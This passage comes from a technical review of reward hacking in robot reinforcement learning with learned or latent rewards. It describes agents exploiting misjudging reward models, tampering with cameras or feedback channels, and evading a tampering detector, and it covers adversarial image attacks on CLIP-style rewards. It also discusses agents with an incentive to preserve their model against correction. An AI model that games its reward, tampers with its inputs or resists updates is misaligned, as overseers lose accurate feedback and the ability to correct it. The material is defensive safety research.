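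Luo and colleagues then ran the drawer policies on a physical robot without further training, in 120 trials per condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer with redrawn scenes | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The increase in wrong-object failures also appeared on the real drawers, where the Robometer and completion policies differed by 14.2 points (95% interval about 4 to 25).

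The repair works because the simulator supplies the true positions of all the objects. A camera in a real kitchen doesn't supply them, so a robot learning there would need a world model good enough to redraw the scene, and the reward would again depend on that model being right. The designers also have to tell the program which objects the instruction names.

### Exploited rewards and uninformative rewards

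A policy trained on a poor reward may learn to score well without doing the task, or it may get too little guidance to learn anything. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by comparing the reward model's highest progress estimate with the highest true reward the robot achieved. They call the failure reward hacking if the estimate is high but the true reward is low, and signal-limited if both are low.

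The paper's own model, SOLE-R1, writes out what has changed in the video before it estimates progress. Robots that started with random movements and learned from these estimates alone reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 supplied the rewards and 5 when Gemini 3 Pro did. Failures with the general-purpose models were mostly reward hacking, while SOLE-R1's rewards more often gave the robot too little signal to learn from. This is safer because the robot learns little instead of learning the wrong behavior.

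The training data made much of the difference. When Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 only on expert videos and reversed versions of them, reward hacking increased substantially because states that looked close to the goal got inflated scores. When they removed the written reasoning, the estimates became flatter and noisier, and more of the failures were signal-limited. Across all the models, they found errors from brief events the model missed, partly visible objects, and robots that held an object near or in line with its goal without finishing the task.

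Gumbsch and colleagues tested a general vision-language model with a generic prompt as a reward function. They asked it whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg and used the yes-or-no answer as the reward. The model often answered yes too early, for example when the robot had only picked the nut up, and the robot exploited these errors. Over five runs, the reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

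Their remedy is to have a second vision-language model rewrite the instruction until the answers match a few human demonstrations. The search maximizes

(share of unfinished clips correctly rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips correctly accepted),

so it puts nearly all the weight on avoiding false alarms. An instruction that makes the model always answer no already scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that finds one rarely recovers. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the search from different starting points and keep the best result. The unfinished clips come from the early parts of successful demonstrations, though, so they contain no robot that finishes the job on the wrong object. The search has no reason to fix the error that Luo and colleagues found.

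### The same video under different wording

A correct reading of the scene shouldn't depend on how someone phrases the instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,390 real-robot videos and 21,673 reworded instructions that three language models had checked for changes in meaning. One video scored 1 out of 5 when the instruction was to pick up a radish and then put it in a pink bowl, but 5 when the instruction was to put the radish in the bowl after picking it up.

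They counted how often the same video got a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. The table gives this share for synonyms and for rewordings that switch between describing the action and describing the goal.

| Model | Synonyms | Goal instead of action, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 16% |
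| RoboReward-8B | 3% | 11% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3% | 9% |

Larger models within a family were not more stable, and written reasoning helped some models and hurt others. The RoboReward models had an advantage because the benchmark's videos come from their own dataset's test split. Stability also didn't guarantee accuracy, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely changed its verdict in response to synonyms but had an average error of about one point out of five.

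Jeung and colleagues also had each model choose the best of 20 attempts at a task. Across 11 models, those with higher contradiction rates chose worse attempts, and the rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the loss in true progress. Averaging the scores over several wordings reduced the contradictions, as did fine-tuning a small model with a penalty on disagreement between wordings. The fine-tuning cut that model's contradiction rate on the hardest rewordings from 20% to 6%.

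The robot doesn't choose the wording, so it can't exploit this weakness directly. But a score that changes with the phrasing depends on more than where the radish is, and the fixed wording designers choose may favor one kind of mistake.

### Optimized images

Someone who knows a frozen encoder's weights can search for images that fool it. *FPT-Noise* (2025) describes the standard attack on CLIP as a classifier. The attacker looks for a small change δ to an image x,

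δ = argmax L(x + δ, t_c), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is CLIP's classification loss for the correct label t_c, and ε keeps the change too small for people to notice. The search repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the loss and scales the change back whenever it exceeds the limit. To attack a CLIP reward, one would replace L with the similarity between the image and the instruction.

There seems to be no published experiment that does this to a CLIP, VIP or LIV reward and then measures what a robot learns. The closest result is from Bhosikar and colleagues, who misdirected LeWorldModel's planner with barely visible changes to a goal image. CLIP rewards are probably vulnerable too, since they use the same encoder as the classifier. It is less certain that a robot would find such an input, because the attacker adjusts every pixel using the encoder's gradients, while a robot trained on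 the score can only move things in front of a camera and observe the reward.

### Misreadings and tampering

Most of these failures are misreadings rather than input tampering, because the model gives the wrong score to an accurate camera image.

| Failure | What the images show | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The robot opens the wrong drawer and scores well | The wrong drawer, open | Misreading |
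| The robot drops the marker and the score stays high | The dropped marker | Misreading |
| The verdict changes with the wording | The same scene each time | Misreading |
| The object is partly out of view | An accurate but incomplete scene | Too little information, or tampering if the robot blocks the view to raise its score |
| The robot holds a photograph or printed pattern up to the lens | A scene that isn't there | Input tampering |
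| Someone alters the pixels after the camera has recorded them | An altered scene | Input tampering, if the agent does it |

A better reward model could fix the misreadings without any change to the robot, but it might still accept the photograph.

Luo and colleagues' reward camera is separate from the two cameras that the policy uses, which, according to Everitt and colleagues' analysis, strengthens the incentive to tamper. The experiment didn't track tampering, but the reweighting formula suggests when it would spread. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's attempts put a convincing picture in front of the reward camera and scored 0.95. With the other scores as in the drawer example, the share of such attempts would rise to about 0.3% at t = 2 and 7% at t = 10. If the starting policy never did this, the formula would keep the share at zero. But real fine-tuning also produces behavior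 that the starting policy never showed, so a low starting rate delays the problem but doesn't rule it out.

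## What fails when the model keeps learning and shares its encoder with the policy

A frozen reward model keeps its mistakes, such as Robometer's high scores for opening the wrong drawer. The agent's model can instead keep learning while the agent acts, as in RIG, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. This puts two of the six conditions at risk, because the reward function may change and the model may come to affect the world other than through the agent's actions.

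### The same belief in a different code

Everitt and colleagues describe two models that both assign 90% probability to state 1 and 10% to state 2. The first model encodes this as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose state 1 means that the cup is in the drawer, and the designers wrote a reward function that returns the first number in the encoding. The cup robot can try to move the cup into the drawer, which works 90% of the time, or leave it on the counter.

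| Plan | Probability that the cup ends in the drawer | Old code | Reward | New code | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cup | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| Leave it | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |

After the update, the robot leaves the cup on the counter, and if the cup is already in the drawer, the robot takes it out. The reward function has not changed, and the new model predicts camera images exactly as well as the old one, so checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the change. Behavior that contradicts itself in this way is *time-inconsistent*.

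Re-encoding the goal image after every update keeps a distance reward the same if training only swaps the two latent coordinates. If the current image's encoding changes from (1, 2) to (2, 1) and the goal's from (4, 6) to (6, 4), the distance is still 5. Re-encoding does not help if training changes the distances themselves. If every coordinate halves, the distance falls to 2.5, and the agent starts getting a sparse reward with a threshold of 3 although the cup hasn't moved.

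### Protecting the model or ignoring its changes

An agent that plans ahead can respond to such changes in two ways (Claims 8 and 9). A TI-considering agent may try to preserve its present model, while a TI-ignoring agent plans as if the model will never change.

Preserving the model also preserves its errors. Suppose the robot wrongly predicts that holding up a photograph puts the cup in the drawer with probability 0.95, against 0.9 for moving the cup. An update would correct this error, and the robot would then move the cup. Under its present model, that plan is 0.05 less likely to succeed, so the robot has a small reason to avoid the update. It would have no such reason if it expected the update to keep its present objective intact.

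The TI-ignoring agent accepts the correction but may waste its work. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that pushes rocks into the goal area and later, after its reward function changes, removes them to make room for diamonds. They prefer one agent or the other depending on whether preventing accidents matters more than letting the user make changes. The TI-ignoring agent can be simpler to build, but it optimizes for a hypothetical future in which it keeps its current objective, which may restrict how designers can train it.

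How the learning algorithm updates its value estimates may determine whether the agent takes later changes into account. SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the action that currently looks best. Everitt and colleagues point to analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA naturally take later changes into account and that Q-learning naturally ignores them.

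In deep reinforcement learning, an optimizer also changes the encoder at every update, regardless of what the agent would prefer. The reward can therefore change even if the agent does nothing to its model. This can happen in three ways, depending on what the policy and the model share.

| What they share | How the reward goes wrong | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients: losses for the policy, value or reward also train the encoder | Training changes the score by moving the encodings | Fixed reward function, and task-bearing beliefs if the encoder merges states |
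| Data: the policy's own experience trains the encoder | The agent's actions determine which situations the encoder can tell apart | Fixed reward function, and private model if the latent state triggers events in the world |
| Imagination: the policy learns from the model's predictions | The policy moves toward situations that the model predicts wrongly | Correct reading if the model is frozen, fixed reward function if it is retrained |

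Sharing an encoder does not by itself break the private-model condition, because the policy uses the latent state to choose actions, and the condition allows a model to influence the world through actions.

### Gradients that reach the encoder

The danger is clearest when the policy's loss also trains the encoder. Suppose the cup robot's encoder multiplies its two numbers by a weight w, so that the distance to the goal is 5w and the reward is −5w. Training can then raise the reward by improving the policy or by lowering w. With a learning rate of 0.01, each update lowers w by 0.05, so w falls from 1 to 0 after 20 updates. The encoder then maps every image to (0, 0), and the reward is at its maximum of 0 even though the cup is still on the counter.

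The optimizer produced this result by changing the encoder, without any action by the agent, so an analysis of the agent's incentives would miss it. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, for example, trace paths from the agent's decisions to its reward.

Designers usually block this path. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BeJEPA*, trained a controller for a humanoid robot whose reward is the similarity between the encodings of its current state and its goal state,

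r = ⟨E(s), z_g⟩ = d − ½‖E(s) − z_g‖²,

where d is the number of dimensions. The encoder E keeps learning throughout training, so the reward keeps changing. But when the training program updates the policy, it leaves the encoder fixed. It also scales every vector to the same length, which rules out shrinking, and a further loss discourages redundant features.

Two prediction losses train BeJEPA's encoder. The dynamics loss measures errors in predicting the next latent state after an action. The successor loss measures errors in predicting the average of the latent states that the policy will visit later, weighted toward the earlier ones. Multiplying that average by the goal vector gives the policy's value, so the successor loss is a kind of value loss. Yan and colleagues blocked the gradients of each loss in turn and measured how far the robot was from its target position.

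| Losses that train the encoder | Closest approach | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics and successor | 0.16 m | 0.64 m |
| Dynamics only | 0.22 m | 0.89 m |
| Successor only | 0.65 m | 1.23 m |

The encoder worked best when a value-like loss helped shape it, which is evidence against blocking all gradients from such losses. The result also shows that a reward can change throughout training and still produce good behavior. This is an easy test of the reward, though, because the encoder receives the robot's position and heading directly and doesn't have to infer them from camera images.

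An experiment with a robot that learned from camera images had the opposite result. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, trained robot arms from demonstrations that included no actions or rewards. Their system, MPAIL2, learns a reward that is high for the demonstrations and low for the robot's own past behavior. Its encoder learns only from predicting later latent states. When the researchers let the reward and value losses train the encoder too, as in TD-MPC2, the latent state collapsed in four of five runs. During the collapse, the reward could not separate demonstrations from the robot's own data, and the robot's total successes fell by more than half.

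The two experiments add different losses. BeJEPA's successor loss trains the encoder to help predict where the robot will go, and the targets come from the robot's movements. MPAIL2's reward is still being learned, and its target changes as the robot improves. This is my best reading of the difference, but the experiments also use different sensors, robots and safeguards against collapse.

Even with a separate encoder, MPAIL2's reward changed quickly early in training, and the policy lagged behind it. Running the planner, which scores plans with the current reward, succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than running the policy alone. Once the reward settled, the policy did better than the planner. The success rate for pushing a block was 100% at the best saved checkpoint and 62% at the last. Part of that gap comes from choosing the best checkpoint after training, but Han and colleagues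 acknowledge that performance can decay late in this kind of training.

Hansen and Wang found no significant effect when they sent reward gradients into the prediction model of their Dreamer 4 reproduction. After 30,000 further training steps, the model's advantage over repeating the last frame was 3.14 decibels with reward training and 3.01 without. This is reassuring about prediction quality but is weak evidence about drift, because the tokenizer stayed frozen, the data were recorded in advance, and no policy was trying to raise the predicted reward.

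Losses unrelated to reward can also change a shared encoder. In *VIGOR* (2026), the dynamics model, value networks and planner all use one encoder. Training the dynamics model to make consistent predictions for altered images can distort that encoder, and the error spreads through every later step of a predicted sequence. To counter this, *VIGOR* adds a loss that keeps the encoding of a strongly altered frame close to that of a mildly altered one.

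### A policy that chooses the encoder's data

RIG's autoencoder learns from the images that its agent collects, so the meaning of the latent vectors changes while the policy is using them. The images that reach the encoder also change as the policy changes. Castanet and colleagues consider this second change necessary, since an agent that never sees anything new can't extend its representation.

They tested the loop in four mazes and on a robot arm surrounded by walls, with 4 million steps and six runs per setting. They measured success by the agent's true position, which the agent never received. RIG stopped improving when it could reach only part of each environment. Its encoder represents the places the agent often visits, so the goals it imagines are in those places, and practicing them sends the agent back there. DRAG, which gives more weight to poorly represented images, reached much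 more of each environment.

For a latent-goal reward, this loop determines which mistakes the agent will correct. If the cup robot rarely opens the drawer, its encoder gets little training in telling an empty drawer from a full one, and a goal vector for "cup in the drawer" may be close to the encodings of both. If the robot learns to hold up the photograph, its training data will come to consist mostly of images of the photographed drawer, with few of the real drawer for comparison. The tests on mazes and the walled-in arm included no such trick, so this is a prediction from the mechanism.

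*Generative Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a problem in practice much like the swapped belief code, but with actions instead of beliefs. Its policy chooses a latent vector, and a decoder turns the vector into a movement. When the researchers retrained the decoder but kept the policy, performance dropped immediately because the policy had learned the old decoder's code. Resetting the policy to a standard starting distribution after each decoder update prevented this. Performance also dropped repeatedly when the decoder trained on vectors chosen by the changing policy, and training it on vectors from a fixed distribution stopped these drops. The researchers tested this on a single simulated task.

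RIG also violates the private-model condition in a small way. It can end an attempt as soon as the encoding of the current image is close enough to the goal. If the robot's surroundings are then reset, the latent state has affected the world other than through the robot's actions. The robot has no incentive to exploit this as long as its training ignores whatever follows the end of an attempt. If its training counted later attempts, it could gain by triggering a reset, for example to get a cup back within reach.

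### A policy trained in imagination

Dreamer agents improve their policies on futures that the model predicts. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, points out that these imagined data follow the current policy, so the model's errors compound along the paths the policy takes. A model that was accurate for the behavior in its training data can become inaccurate as the policy improves.

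*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round. Suppose the cup robot can place the cup in the drawer, which works 90% of the time, or toss it, which works 30% of the time. A model that gives tossing a 95% chance, and so ranks it above placing, is exploitable. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. For rewards, certain conditions guarantee that a finite set of policies contains no such reversal, but the paper finds no counterpart for world models. It therefore defines a weaker form of exploitation and derives a horizon within which an agent can avoid it.

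A planner can correct a bad plan when the next camera image arrives, but a policy trained in imagination keeps the mistake in its weights until someone collects new data.

*Dream to Remember* (2026) limits the damage by restricting the imagined reward. A small frozen classifier on top of the frozen encoder predicts whether a latent state satisfies the task, and the policy earns reward for each imagined step that the classifier marks as solved. The imagined sequence ends once the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.90, so the policy can't keep collecting reward after finishing. The researchers trained no reward for another world model because it was too inaccurate to optimize a policy in.

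The cutoff might create its own shortcut. If the classifier marks a state as solved when its confidence is above 0.5, a policy that keeps the classifier's confidence at 0.8 for ten steps earns a reward of 10, while one that raises it to 0.95 immediately earns about 1. Unless another part of the objective compensates, the policy earns more reward by almost finishing a task than by finishing it.

The alternative is to keep correcting the model. The survey describes World-VLA-Loop, which trains robot policies in a model that predicts frames and success, then retrains the model on the updated policy's attempts. It does this because a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. Retraining corrects the model's predictions in those states, but it also changes the function that produces the reward.

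Dreamer 4 has a safeguard for the private-model condition as it applies to imagined experience. Special tokens carry the task description and feed the policy and reward heads. These tokens can read the rest of the transformer's state, but the tokens that predict the future can't read them. Without this barrier, the model might predict a cup in the drawer because the task was to put one there. Hafner and colleagues call the separation crucial for avoiding such causal confusion. They also note that the dynamics, policy and reward losses must stay active while the shared network trains in imagination, to preserve those functions.

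### A frozen judge and an updated judge

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, directly compared frozen and updated latent rewards. They trained a video generator, which plays the role of the policy but takes no actions in an environment. The generator turns random noise into a compressed video in small steps, and a reward head scores the unfinished latent vectors. The head learned from pairs of videos in which one was preferred to the other. It reads the generator's internal features, so training the generator also changes the head's input.

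With a frozen head and no other constraint, the reward rose to about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates. The videos began to blur by step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. Adding a loss that kept the generator close to real videos slowed the failure. With this loss, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while the share of videos with noticeable motion fell from 68% to 28%.

The head's input features changed during this run, but its average score for real videos only went from 0.55 to 0.54. Its average score for generated videos rose from 0.67 to 0.78. The generator's videos had mostly moved away from those the head had learned to judge. In a larger sample of real and generated videos, only 1.3% of each video's nearest neighbors in the head's features came from the other group.

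Su and colleagues then kept retraining the head on the generator's latest output. The table shows scores from a standard video benchmark, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Reward head | Step | Motion | Image quality | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Frozen | 500 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 80.6 |
| Updated, without anchors | 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| Updated, without anchors | 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
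| Updated, with anchors (CORE) | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |

The updated head without anchors first improved the videos, then made the generator produce nearly static ones. Static videos score well on consistency between frames, so the two consistency measures and the smoothness measure rose during the collapse. The aesthetic score also rose. The paper's figures for the frozen head are less consistent across tables. Another table gives 54.2 for motion and 67.1 for image quality at step 500, so the evidence that quality fell is stronger than the evidence about which kind fell first.

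CORE ties both the head and the generator to real videos. The head's loss is

softplus(s_gen − s_good) + 0.5 × softplus(s_poor − s_good),

where each s is the head's score for a generated, a preferred real or a less-preferred real video, and softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ). The second term keeps the head judging quality, because a head that only separated real from generated videos would reward looking real. The generator gains nothing from its score once it matches that of a real video for the same prompt, which happened on 44% of its steps. Another term pulls its features toward those of that real video.

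These anchors probably matter more than the retraining, because the head without them also learned from the generator's latest output and still collapsed. CORE's head gave real and generated videos nearly the same score, about 0.55. Su and colleagues attribute the extra motion to the generator copying movement from the matched real videos. Their evidence comes from one fairly small generator and stops at 600 steps.

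If designers freeze a latent reward model, its standard stays fixed, but it can't assess situations that appear only because the agent has optimized against it. Updating the model lets it learn about those situations, but its standard can then drift along with the agent unless something outside the training loop keeps it fixed.

CORE uses ranked pairs of real videos for this. A robot could use demonstrations in the same way, much as MPAIL2 scores its own behavior below them. But if the cup robot's photograph reproduces the camera image from a demonstration, a judge that sees only single frames must give both images the same score. So each update that lowers the photograph's score also lowers the score of the real cup in the drawer.

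## Designs that could restore the guarantee

Demonstrations can't train a judge that takes single frames as input to prefer the real cup to its photograph. Researchers have tried other changes, such as to the experience the agent learns from, how it infers its utility function, and the encoder its reward uses. Each change restores one or two of the six conditions and depends on others holding.

### Screening an experience before learning from it

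The cup robot with a reward head went wrong after one accidental tap on the counter, because training taught the head that tapping pays. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, designed a check that treats each new experience as a proposal to change the agent. It works alongside an ordinary learner that has a reward model R and a value network Q:

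1. The agent acts and compares the reward it receives with R's prediction. If the two nearly agree, it learns from the experience as usual.
2. If they disagree, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps (5,000 in the gridworld settings). Only one copy's data include the new experience.
3. It runs both copies' policies for n steps in a model of the environment and scores them with the agent's present R and Q:

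   R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

4. The agent keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

When the cup robot taps, it gets a reward of 1 where the reward head predicted 0, which triggers the check. The copy that learns from the tap starts tapping, which the current head scores at 0. The copy that doesn't learn from it keeps moving the cup, which the same head scores at 0.9, so the robot discards that experience.

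The long forecast in step 2 is necessary. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after a single update, the check didn't reliably prevent hacking. The policy changes only once the value network assigns a higher value to the new behavior, and by then the reward model scores it higher too.

They also prove a guarantee. If the score is always within ε of the true return, accepting an experience costs at most 2ε of true return compared with ignoring it. When the environment model is exact,

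ε ≤ (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) × (largest error in R) + γⁿ × (largest error in Q).

With the gridworld settings of γ = 0.95 and n = 30, the two multipliers are about 15.7 and 0.21. A reward model that is off by 0.05 somewhere therefore allows a loss of about 1.6, even with a perfect value network. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real loss to be smaller, because both copies face the same scoring errors, which partly cancel.

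The experiments covered four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. In one task, a robot arm received a bonus of 50 for holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps. Ordinary learners exploited loopholes like this one, while agents with the check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training the simulated robots with the check took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

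The check needs some initial experience that contains no hacking, and without that experience the agent behaves like an ordinary learner. Agents whose reward model was frozen after this initial training matched the true-reward agent on five of the seven tasks. The rest of the method made a clear difference in a task where an agent can take a forbidden shortcut when its supervisor is absent. Agents with the frozen reward model began taking that shortcut.

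The most important result for latent-goal agents comes from a gridworld about watering tomatoes. The agent can tamper with its input by stepping on a bucket, which makes every tile look like a watered tomato. The check worked there only because the researchers scored the policies with a model that tracked the real tomatoes. The check can therefore keep a reward function from drifting, but it doesn't give the agent beliefs about the things its task concerns. If the cup robot's reward model scores single images, the robot will predict a reward of 1 for the photograph and receive 1, so nothing will trigger the check.

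### Taking one action and asking about another

An earlier remedy separates the action the agent performs from the action it gets feedback on. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy. It performs one and asks a supervisor about the other, and training reinforces only the action it asked about. The supervisor's approval has to account for the action's long-term consequences, because the agent doesn't look ahead.

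Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for moving the cup and 0 for tapping, and each tap adds 5 to whatever feedback the robot receives at that step. The robot taps 2% of the time, so tapping adds an average of 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 to the feedback on either question.

| Action | True approval | Feedback when the robot asks about the action it takes | Average feedback when it asks about an independent action |
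|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cup | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Tap | 0 | 5 | 0.1 |

Decoupling keeps the true difference of 1 between the actions. In general, if c is the corruption and δ(k) the approval for the queried action k, the average policy update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)],

and the last factor is always 0. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about.

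Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulator that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built to have no secure reward channel. REALab stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks in the agent's 3D world. Pushing one block corrupts a single reading, and pushing the other corrupts all later ones. The agent's task was to collect apples, including a large one behind a locked door.

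| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learning with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% suggests that almost all the contact that remained under decoupled approval was accidental. The detector caught every tampering episode of an agent it wasn't trained on, but the agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the blocks and nudge each a little at a time. These results come from two training runs per method, and the simulated supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards.

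Decoupled approval doesn't transfer easily to latent-goal rewards. A reward based on distance to a goal image scores only the image that follows the action taken, so it can't evaluate an action the robot merely considered. The photograph covering the camera also violates the assumption that corruption doesn't depend on which action is being evaluated. A supervisor watching through that camera would approve of standing still and disapprove of reaching for the counter.

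### Learning the utility function without steering the evidence

If designers can't write the utility function, the agent can treat rewards as evidence about that function, but it may then falsify the evidence. Everitt and Hutter's *value reinforcement learning* addresses this by constraining the agent's actions. In their chess example, the agent thinks losing is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, and a neutral position is worth 0 either way. Without the constraint, it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1. That report fits only the hypothesis that losing is good, so the agent becomes certain of it and values its plan at 1.

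The constraint allows an action only if two probabilities, B(r | s) and C(r | s), are equal for every reward r in every state s that the action might lead to. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report r, taking any rigging into account. C(r | s) is the probability of r according to the agent's beliefs about the utility function. In the lost position with the rigged sensor, the probability of a reward of 1 is 1 under B but 1/3 under C, so the agent cannot go there. It can lose without rigging the sensor, but the expected utility of that is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

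Everitt and Hutter prove that this removes the incentive to wirehead. When B and C agree, averaging over the possible rewards gives back the agent's original beliefs:

Σ over r of B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = Σ over r of C(u) C(r | s, u) = C(u).

An agent can still learn from the reward it actually receives, but it can't choose an action in order to be persuaded. The value of an action becomes

V(a) = Σ over s and u of B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

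which no longer contains the reward.

This approach suits neural networks better than Hibbard's, because designers don't have to interpret the state or list the ways of tampering. To work out C, they need a few states where they know the sensors are accurate. In a toy test with ten candidate utility functions, two such states were enough. The constrained agent could usually choose only states with accurate sensors, while an ordinary reward maximizer always tampered with its sensor.

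The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences as an open question. They also ask how well the theorem holds when B and C agree only approximately. Two learned networks would almost never agree exactly, and any tolerance the designers allow would let the agent steer its evidence to some degree. The constraint also permits some harmless tampering. In the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies it because the agent expected 0.

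### Keeping the reward matched to a changing encoder

When the encoder keeps learning, designers can compute the reward from a frozen earlier copy. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures the effect in language models, using an extra reward term computed from embeddings. Over 1,000 training steps, the term's output had a variance of 0.002 with a frozen encoder and 0.087 with the policy's changing encoder. The frozen copy needed no extra memory, because this kind of training already keeps a reference model.

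A robot would have to store and run a frozen copy of the old encoder alongside the new one. If it plans in latent space, its world model predicts states in the new encoder's code, which the old reward function can't use. It would then also need a second predictor for the old code or a learned translation from the new code to the old. The frozen encoder would still miss any features it failed to represent when it was frozen.

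The alternative is to refit the reward whenever the model changes, which also removes a TI-considering agent's reason to protect its model. For the cup robot, engineers could store video clips whose outcomes a person has checked, encode them again after each update and refit the reward to them. Some of the clips would have to be ones where the picture doesn't match the cup's actual location.

Refitting can fail without warning. Han and colleagues tested one version of the learned reward that scored states together with actions, and late in training it ranked the robot's episodes no better than chance. Their trained policy also lagged behind a changing reward more than their planner did, so refitting seems to suit planners, and a frozen copy of the reward seems to suit trained policies.

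### Clear beliefs and familiar states

One remedy for misreading is to reward the agent only when it is confident that it has succeeded, as Everitt and colleagues suggest. In the shut-drawer example, a confidence threshold that was too low gave the robot a reason not to look inside. A threshold of 0.99 nearly removes that reason, but a robot that never becomes that confident gets no reward and has nothing to learn from. The rule also relies on the robot's confidence, which a planner's search can exploit.

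The other remedy penalizes unfamiliar latent states, on the theory that a reward model errs most on inputs unlike its training data. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, report good results for language models. They train a reward model with an information bottleneck, which makes its latent vector keep what predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. Then they measure how far each response lies from those the language model gave before reinforcement learning, using the squared Mahalanobis distance

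d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where h is the response's latent vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the earlier responses. Suppose the familiar vectors center on (4, 6) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A response at (5, 7) has d² = 2 and one at (8, 9) has d² = 25. In two dimensions, a familiar response would exceed 9.2 only 1% of the time, so the method flags the second response.

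Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were outliers. Penalizing the distance during training reduced hacking and improved responses, again as judged by GPT-4.

Similar scores did little better than guessing on latent planners. Tian and colleagues found that the predicted end states of adversarial plans were as close to the training data as real frames are, for all but one plan on Wall and 95% of plans on Cube. Scores based on the planned actions reached at most 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube, where 0.5 is guessing. The language-model score probably works better because it is computed from a response the model actually wrote, not a prediction picked by a search. A familiarity penalty would also favor the photograph, which was closer to the goal vector than the real drawer was.

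Scores that use information beyond the final state have done better. The round-trip check compares predicted states with the planned actions, and rescoring a redrawn scene removes credit for objects the instruction doesn't mention.

### A sensor that the photograph doesn't fool

No reward function can recover a fact that the sensors never recorded. REALab includes meters that measure the simulator's true state, such as the number of apples collected. Only the program that provides feedback can read them. The supervisor therefore has good information, but the agent can still push the blocks that carry the feedback. Kumar and colleagues designed the meters this way because supervisors often know things about the task that the agent's camera doesn't show.

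The cup robot could instead have a scale in the drawer, and its world model could learn to predict the scale's readings. If the robot has only a camera, remembering the cup while the lens is covered improves predictions only once the lens clears. With the scale, a model that forgets the cup will mispredict the weight at every step, so ordinary training much more strongly favors keeping the cup's location in the belief state.

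As with the scale under the diamond, this helps only while the robot can't fool both sensors at once, though measurement-tampering detectors could learn from failed attempts. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely against more capable agents. On that view, the scale's main value is to improve the robot's beliefs, so that it gains nothing by fooling the camera.

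### An experiment on the whole design

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed attaching a delusion box to standard reinforcement learning environments, and building environments where such a box arises naturally. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have done this with a latent planner while varying both the encoder and the reward, though the closest studies each do part of it.

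| Study | Plans in latent space | Can tamper | Checks the outcome independently | Varies encoder training and reward source together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metoyer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opryshko and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uesato and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Africa and Ting | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tian and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |

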